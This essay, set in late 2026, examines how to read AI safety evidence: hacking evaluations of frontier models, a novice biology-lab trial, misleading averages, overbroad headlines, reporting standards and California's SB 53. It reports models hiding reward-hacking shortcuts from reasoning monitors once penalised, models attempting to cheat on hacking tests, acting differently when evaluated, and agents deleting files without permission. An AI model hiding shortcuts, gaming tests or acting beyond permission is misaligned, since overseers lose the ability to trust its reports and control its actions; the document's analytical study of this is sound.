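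In one contrary case, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. But if those tools had already found nearly everything, even a far better model would have found little more, so this case couldn't have shown a large improvement.

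Epoch AI concludes that Mythos made a real jump in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them is uncertain and probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Measuring that gain would require giving Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then counting the confirmed flaws each one finds. Until that is done, the claim that Mythos was a leap in hacking ability is well supported only for exploitation.

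### Less talk of cheating, more cheating

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which an indicator improved while the behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google did not use the run for any product.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the full report. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

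If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of them in the solutions, the figures for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in hacking-related words greatly overstates the drop in open shortcuts, and is even more misleading as a measure of shortcuts overall. The model presumably used fewer of these words even when it still mentioned what it was doing. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that training had fixed more than half of the problem.

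In a comparable Google run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the other run. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

When two indicators conflict like this, the one closer to the harm, here the solutions, deserves more trust. An indicator can also become misleading if developers train the model, even by accident, to do well on it, but this doesn't always happen. For example, when OpenAI's o3 stopped reasoning about graders in the log-falsifying scenario described earlier, its measured misconduct fell too.

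### When two testers agree

Results that agree need the same checks, because two tests can share a flaw or support a weaker claim than people assume. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and later concluded that the model had reached it. In December, AISI reported that its own test on a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, supported that rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

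EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures matter just as much, because they show that the test was hard enough to distinguish between the models.

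This agreement is stronger evidence than a repeat of OpenAI's tests would have been, because leaked benchmark answers could not have helped Astra through AISI's new network. OpenAI had worried that public benchmarks might have leaked into Astra's training data. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the public ExploitBench but 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws.

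The result alone still does not prove the rating. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened targets, and the first of the two ways to meet it requires exploits in many real systems. AISI used one simulated network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

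Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with AISI's, since the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The word "hardened" may hide the difference. AISI's network had passed a security review, but it lacked the people who would normally respond to an intrusion. Irregular also scored the models on separate skills:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
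|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

An evaluation on an unwatched network tests the ability to avoid detection less than any other skill. The two evaluations are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that Astra is much better than its predecessor at breaking in but perhaps no better at avoiding detection.

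### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Combining evidence is harder when the studies differ in method, date and question. For example, the best experiment on whether AI models help novices make progress towards biological weapons found little effect, but developers have still tightened their precautions.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the frontier models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples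 did not.

The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The "risk ratio" in the table is the success rate with AI models divided by the rate without them.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
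|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Core tasks, estimate from a pooled model | | | 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
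| A typical task of this kind, from the same model | | | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

P is the probability of seeing an advantage at least this large for the AI group if the models had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. Among all participants, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but the difference was not significant on any single task.

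The significant result for regular attenders is only suggestive, because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions and is one of several comparisons. Four independent tests of a useless treatment have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

The researchers chose the analysis behind the two pooled estimates after seeing how few people had finished. It combines all five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task. Other measures also favored the AI group. It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

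Some details of the trial help explain why the benefit was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements better than text does. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

### "No significant difference" is not "no effect"

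The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In the internet group, 6.6% succeeded, so the interval is compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. That is too wide to support a headline saying that AI doesn't help novices.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the low rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group completing the tasks.

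The likelihood ratio introduced earlier shows how much the null result should change someone's mind. A non-significant result has a probability of about 0.64 if models double the odds and about 0.95 if they have no effect, given a 5% chance of a false alarm. The ratio is 0.67, so a reader who thought the two equally likely should now give the doubling a 40% chance. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22%.

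The trial was much more informative about very large effects. The planners assumed that 40.4% of the AI group, about 31 people, would be able to finish, but only four did. A fair summary is that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase what these novices could do in eight weeks, but may have given them a modest advantage.

Earlier trials add little to this. According to Hong and colleagues, most public studies with human participants tested planning on paper or looking up information, and the few hands-on studies had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. In a trial with five people in each group, even three successes against none would not be statistically significant (P = 0.083). A planning study can be larger and cheaper, but it leaves out the manual work that most people in the Massachusetts laboratory failed at.

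### From mid-2025 models to Mythos 5.2

The strongest models in the trial were from summer 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Whether a later model would help more depends on what was holding the novices back. A model that makes fewer errors in DNA sequences could help a great deal if those errors were the main obstacle, but improved written advice might change little if the obstacle was clumsy technique. People have also had another year to learn how to use these tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

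Anthropic's judgements concern later models and different thresholds. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the company's lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. None of this contradicts the trial:

| Source | Model | Question | Answer |
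|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models | Do novices complete more laboratory work? | No significant difference, possibly a modest benefit |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | Can it substantially help people with biology, without filters? | Yes, for some, including laboratory experts |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Does it need the protections for known weapons? | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Has it crossed the threshold for novel weapons? | No |

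The four rows concern different questions, so counting the first and last as findings of safety and the middle two as findings of danger would not show that the evidence is evenly split. A "no" about novel weapons, for example, is not evidence about known ones. The Fable 5 dispute became confused in a similar way, with officials talking about what the underlying model could do and Anthropic about what one bypass had revealed.

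In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. These positions are consistent, because people may have other reasons to think a model is below a threshold even if the tests are poor. But if the next model's test results would be much the same whether or not it had made a leap, a reassuring result would deserve very little weight.

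Models from mid-2025 gave novices at most a modest advantage in the laboratory tasks tested. Models from late 2026 probably help more when their safeguards are off, but neither the trial nor the developers' thresholds measure how much more.

### Why studies are not votes

Counting the studies on each side of a disagreement can give the wrong answer when the studies are small. Suppose AI models double novices' odds of success, and ten teams each run a trial like the one in Massachusetts, with a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A majority of the ten would find a significant effect only about 11% of the time. Running more trials makes the count less reliable, because with a hundred of them a majority would almost certainly miss the effect. But if the ten teams pooled their data, they would have about 1,500 participants and would detect the effect nearly every time.

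Pooling works only if the trials test the same question on similar models and people. When they don't, it is better to consider how different each result would have been if the claim were false. Take the claim that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into networks. Irregular's network challenges show a small difference (100% against 94%), and its evasion challenges show almost none. On AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. AISI's test should decide the matter, even though the other two tests count against the claim, because it was the only one on which a large improvement in breaking in could show up. Even an enormous improvement could have added only six points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the network challenges, and the evasion challenges measure a separate ability.

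Weighting results like this leaves room for bias, since people can always find a reason to discount a test they dislike. Readers can guard against this by judging a test's power before seeing the result, or at least by applying the same standard to results they like and results they don't. A reader who dismisses ExploitBench because Astra scored 100% on it should also stop citing it when a favourite model scores 100%.

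### How an average hides a serious failure

Suppose two invented models each face 100 harmful requests in five categories. The table shows how many requests each model refuses.

| Category | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 99 | 90 |
| Harassment | 99 | 90 |
| Fake reviews | 99 | 90 |
| Password theft | 99 | 90 |
| Nerve agents | 60 | 95 |
| Average | 91.2 | 91.0 |

Model P has a better average than Model Q, with 44 failures to Model Q's 45. But 40 of Model P's failures help someone with a nerve agent, compared with five of Model Q's. The average hides this difference, and adding more categories of minor harm would hide it further. If there were 20 categories and Model P scored 99 in the other 19, it would average about 97 with the same 40 nerve agent failures.

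The usual remedy is to weight the scores, but then someone has to decide how many scam emails are as bad as one set of instructions for a nerve agent. If the answer is a million, the weighted average is effectively the nerve-agent score, and it would be simpler to report that score. If people disagree about the weights, a single number also hides their disagreement.

Someone choosing among fifty products can't study every category for each one, so a summary is useful. One solution is to set a minimum for each severe harm and average the remaining categories only for models that meet every minimum. With a minimum of 90 refusals for nerve agents, Model P drops out before anyone calculates its average.

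## Wording and reporting the finding

A headline loses information, much as an average does, and people who repeat a finding seldom add back what the headline left out. The AISI cheating study is a useful example because AISI stated its main result in one careful sentence: "Every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat".

### From AISI's page to the headlines

In its sentence, AISI claims only that the models it tested tried to cheat. The sentence doesn't give the rate, which was between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. In the line under the page's title, AISI claims more broadly to find cheating "in all of our capability evaluations", although the analysis below it covers only hacking tests. AISI therefore did some of the broadening itself, before any journalist was involved.

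The Next Web ran the headline "Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated", which drops "attempted". The Decoder kept "tried to cheat" and added that these were cybersecurity evaluations. CyberScoop's headline, "AI models keep getting caught cheating", is a generic statement that doesn't mention the tested set. Its subheading limits the claim to the tested models, but changes "every" to "nearly every" and adds that the models tried to "scam". A picture caption mentions "some level of deception", although AISI had explained that its label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

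| Wording | Limited to tested models | Attempt, not success | Hacking tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, main sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The Next Web, headline | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Decoder, headline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CyberScoop, headline | No | No | No | No |
| CyberScoop, subheading | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Leaving the rate out of the headline matters more than dropping "attempted", because AISI's definition of cheating already includes failed attempts. The Next Web and The Decoder give the rates later in their articles, but CyberScoop's article doesn't include them. The headline "Five AI models tried to cheat in 8% to 14% of UK hacking tests" would have fitted in the same space.

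Another result changed meaning when CyberScoop reported it. AISI found that models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than 50% of the time, which is a share of answers. CyberScoop wrote that "less than 50 percent said" it was wrong, which sounds like a share of models. If each of the five models had called its cheating wrong in 40% of its answers, AISI's statement would be true even though every model had sometimes admitted wrongdoing.

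### How readers and chatbots broaden a finding

Scientists also leave out the limits of their own results. The psychologist Jasmine DeJesus and three colleagues examined 1,149 articles published in 11 psychology journals in 2015 and 2016. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019), 89% of the research summaries used generic language, such as "what 5-year-olds do" instead of what the five-year-olds in one study did. DeJesus (2020) adds in *How scientists communicate* that generic wording was no more common in studies with larger samples, which would better support broad claims. In three experiments with 1,578 people, readers rated findings as more important when the wording was generic.

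One of the four, Maureen Callanan, advises researchers to use the past tense, as in "the models cheated". Later experiments only partly support this advice. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, showed 101 adults different versions of 18 real health headlines. Changing "helps teens" to "helped teens" did not change how widely people thought the finding applied. Changing "helps teens" to "helps some teens" led them to think it applied slightly less widely.

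In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested 432 people and two chatbots and found that the past tense lowered ratings of how broadly a finding applies by an average of 0.36 on a five-point scale. But psychologists lowered their ratings by about half a point more than laypeople did. The past tense therefore seems to work best on specialists, who need the warning least. For everyone else, it is probably safer to state the limit outright by naming the models or writing "two of five". The experiments used claims about health and psychology, so applying the results to AI headlines is an inference, though a plausible one.

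Leaving out the limit could badly mislead readers. Clelland and Haigh describe earlier experiments about an invented animal, in which people often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of the animals had them. People who were told only that sentence inferred that over 90% did. So a writer could honestly say "frontier models cheat" when only a minority do, and readers could take it to mean that nearly all do.

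Many people now get research findings from chatbot summaries, which add another stage of retelling. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a summary as broader than the original if it turned a quantified result into a generic claim, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The Claude models did so in 20% of cases or fewer.

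Asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain a broad conclusion of this kind. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained one, compared with 65 of the summaries after a simple request and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. All ten models tested are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But when Peters and colleagues asked for the best way to report a finding, the newer ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time. Only 6% of the human participants did, while 64% preferred "this study suggests".

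In their 2025 article, Peters and Chin-Yee write that the chatbots' summaries of abstracts were "twice as likely" as the originals to contain a broad conclusion. That is impossible, because 54% of the originals contained one and twice that is 108%. The figure is an odds ratio, and doubling the odds would raise 54% to about 70%. The finding is still important, but repeating "twice as likely" exaggerates it.

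### Five phrases and what they commit the writer to

Several phrases common in safety reports are compatible with very different states of the evidence.

| Phrase | Could be true even if | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no evidence of misuse" | Nobody looked | What people searched, and how |
| "We did not find a jailbreak" | The testers gave up after an hour | The effort, the access and the chance of finding one |
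| "We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" | The chance is 1%, or 99% | An estimate or an upper bound |
| "The risk is low" | A disaster is unlikely, or a nuisance is common | The harm, the scale and the safeguards assumed |
| "The model is safe" | The writer's standard is very lax | The uses covered and the standard |

A report of "no evidence" means more if someone has looked for evidence. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' platforms, and the logging was off as well. Anthropic could truthfully have said it had no evidence of misuse there before it searched the 133 million exchanges, but the same statement would have meant far more after the search.

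"Did not find" is better because it describes a search. AISI is similarly careful when it writes that, "to the best of our knowledge", no model has cheated without being caught in the results it publishes. The Next Web repeated the claim without that qualifier, which is essential because AISI could not know about cheating it failed to detect.

Critics and defenders of a model can both misuse the phrase "cannot rule out". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. That was a reason to prepare stronger safeguards, but a critic could quote it as an admission that the model had reached the threshold, and a defender could reply that nobody can rule anything out completely. Reporting an upper bound on the failure rate would avoid both problems, at least where testers have a failure rate to report.

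Vishwarupe and colleagues give "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation" as a typical claim, and observe that such claims usually come with a vague method and only internal testers. The meaning of "low" also depends on the scale used. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August was informative mainly because readers could compare it with the company's earlier ratings. They would have learned much less from a first rating of "low" with no definition.

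### Reporting mixed evidence

Summarising a whole field is harder than reporting one team's findings, because the sources disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct", as quoted by Vishwarupe and colleagues. This is a sensible way to summarise mixed evidence, because it states a trend that later evidence could contradict without claiming that testing is useless. However, it leaves out how much harder testing has become and how confident the reviewers are, and a reader would need to know both to decide how far to discount a particular test.

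The review also describes outside assessments of companies' safety practices as "limited and non-standardised". More assessments would make the evidence less limited but would not standardise it.

Another quotation shows how accurate quoting can still leave out a limit on a finding. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that, according to the review, models now "distinguish between evaluation and deployment contexts and alter their behaviour accordingly". The word "models" is outside the quotation marks, so readers can't tell whether the review's sentence was about some models, many or all. This matters because one study described earlier found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. A quotation of a finding should include its subject.

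Expert disagreement also needs its own sentence. "The evidence is mixed" could mean that good studies conflict, that all the studies are weak, or that experts accept the same results but apply different standards of acceptable risk. More testing could resolve a conflict between studies, but it can't settle how much risk people should accept.

### Claim inventories and disclosure tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to make authors list every safety claim in a paper, with the scope statement described earlier and the evidence needed to check it. Each claim would also get one of three disclosure tiers, which limit how much the authors may conclude from it.

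| Tier | When it applies | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Publication would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | The evidence goes to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and the public gets a summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
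| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim, and the reasons for withholding the evidence | Context only, and never "below the threshold" or "ready for release" |

The rule for restricted claims is the most useful part of the proposal. In the paper's invented example, 90 days of monitoring suggest "no incident escalation". This result may be reported, but only as background. The paper calls this "right-scaling", which means reducing a conclusion to what the available evidence can support. TRACE, the audit for test recognition, applies a similar idea by printing the narrower claim next to the original.

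McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed but narrower standard, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while they write, and outsiders can use it to judge a finished report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses it to judge three reports from spring 2025. Those reports came out before the standard, so any gaps in them don't mean that the developers broke a commitment to follow it.

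A developer could meet all 28 criteria while reporting that its model is dangerous, so good reporting doesn't show that a model is safe. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, therefore gives each claim a score for its documentation and a separate label of high, medium or low confidence in the evidence. The score combines eight categories, including scope, threat model and governance, with weights that add up to 100. The category for safeguards and remaining risk has the highest weight, 18, but a document with zero in that category and full marks elsewhere would still score 82, so readers should look at the category scores before the total.

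Outside these proposals, reporting is poor. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, those results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Most of these are ordinary benchmark results, not safety claims, but a safety claim with the same gaps would be just as hard to check.

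### The objections of cost and secrecy

Forms take time, and researchers may fill them in badly or not at all. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that people have not widely adopted such forms, and that new ones duplicate work done for system cards. Their remedy is software that extracts most of the information from existing records, but it can't recover settings that nobody published. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that most authors would only have to answer one screening question, which takes minutes. A full inventory might take several hours, which is little compared with the work behind a serious evaluation.

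Confidential review would cost much more, because the proposal calls for a panel of five to seven people, secure facilities and legal agreements. Its pilot would cover at most five papers per conference, which is enough to find out whether the method works but far too few to check the field as a whole.

Developers also object that publishing tests for weapons or hacking would help attackers. The controlled tier is a good answer, since medical ethics boards already review private patient data without releasing it. That still leaves the problem of finding reviewers who understand the tests and have no ties to the company. Vishwarupe and colleagues would bar panel members from reviewing anyone they had worked with in the previous five years. In such a small field, that rule could exclude many of the best-qualified people.

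A more serious objection is that AI companies can publish safety claims in system cards, which NeurIPS has no power to review. Companies value the prestige of peer review for their research papers, and regulators give it weight, but the claims that accompany a release rarely wait for it. The tiers would do more good if governments or large customers asked for them in system cards too.

### Legal limits on safety claims

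California's SB 53 applies directly to system cards. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains, about a company's compliance with its own safety framework. A company that falsely claimed to have completed the tests its framework requires could therefore break the law even if its model was harmless. A false claim that a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers would probably fall outside the ban, because the harm would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

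The exception for honest mistakes applies only if the statement was "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A company that sincerely believed its filters were running everywhere would meet the good-faith condition, but might still have to show that it was reasonable not to check. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The largest developers are unlikely to worry much about the smaller penalty, but they might worry about a public finding that they had misled people.

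A ban on false statements could also encourage companies to write less or more vaguely. "Low risk" is much harder to prove false than "fewer than 1 in 1,000". When commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed this incentive as the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, one argued that the penalty does more good than harm as long as companies also have to give sufficiently detailed information, which the law probably requires. That seems right, and it makes the required level of detail as important as the penalty.

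California still had choices to make about how to implement SB 53, its frontier AI law, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examined them in November 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's hack, Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A company's compliance with SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it has had no serious incident.

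On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They also quote the companies' executives warning about catastrophic harm. Bot Mutiny reported the next day that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

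Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, cites public statements by AI industry leaders. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, and Elon Musk warned of "civilization destruction". Such statements are good evidence that the leaders knew of a possible danger, but poor evidence about any model now on sale, since they concern the future of the technology as a whole. Amodei could, without contradiction, believe his 1 in 4 estimate and consider Claude safe enough to release today.

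The plaintiffs' own publicity presents an unsettled allegation as fact. The full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the companies' systems as ones "that Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks". Cyberattacks by AI agents have happened, but the claim about bioweapons is an allegation. It would have been accurate to write "that the plaintiffs say could spread bioweapons".

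### Two sentences rewritten

Suppose a university laboratory tests four chat products in October 2026, with their public safeguards on. It sends each product the same 600 varied requests for malicious code, once each. It also runs three of the products as agents on 50 file-management tasks.

| Product | Requests that produced working malicious code | Tasks in which the agent deleted files without permission |
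|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 of 600 | 0 of 50 |
| Birch | 0 of 600 | 4 of 50 |
| Cedar | 3 of 600 | 0 of 50 |
| Dogwood | 0 of 600 | Not tested |

A company's press office might summarise these results as "Leading AI models are safe from misuse", while a campaign group might prefer "AI models write malware and delete people's files". Both summaries are based on real results in the table, but they leave out the products, conditions and rates.

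The "safe" sentence could become: "In October 2026, Alder, Birch and Dogwood produced no working malicious code in 600 requests each, with public safeguards on and one try per request. With 95% confidence, each product's failure rate on requests like these is below about 0.5%."

The "unsafe" sentence could become: "In October 2026, with public safeguards on, Cedar produced working malicious code for 3 of 600 requests, and Birch deleted files without permission in 4 of 50 tasks. Alder did neither, and we did not test Dogwood as an agent."

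The laboratory should publish the two corrected statements together, because a reader who saw only the one about malicious code would think well of Birch. If the laboratory needs a headline, it could use "Two of four AI products failed a safety test", which is short and true.

It should not add that Cedar is the easiest of the four to misuse. If all four were equally likely to produce malicious code, three failures would still all come from the same product about one time in 16. The results also don't show that Alder is safe enough to manage a company's files. Alder made no deletions in 50 tasks, but its true deletion rate could still be as high as 5.8%. A company that will accept a rate of no more than 1% would need to see 299 tasks without a deletion.
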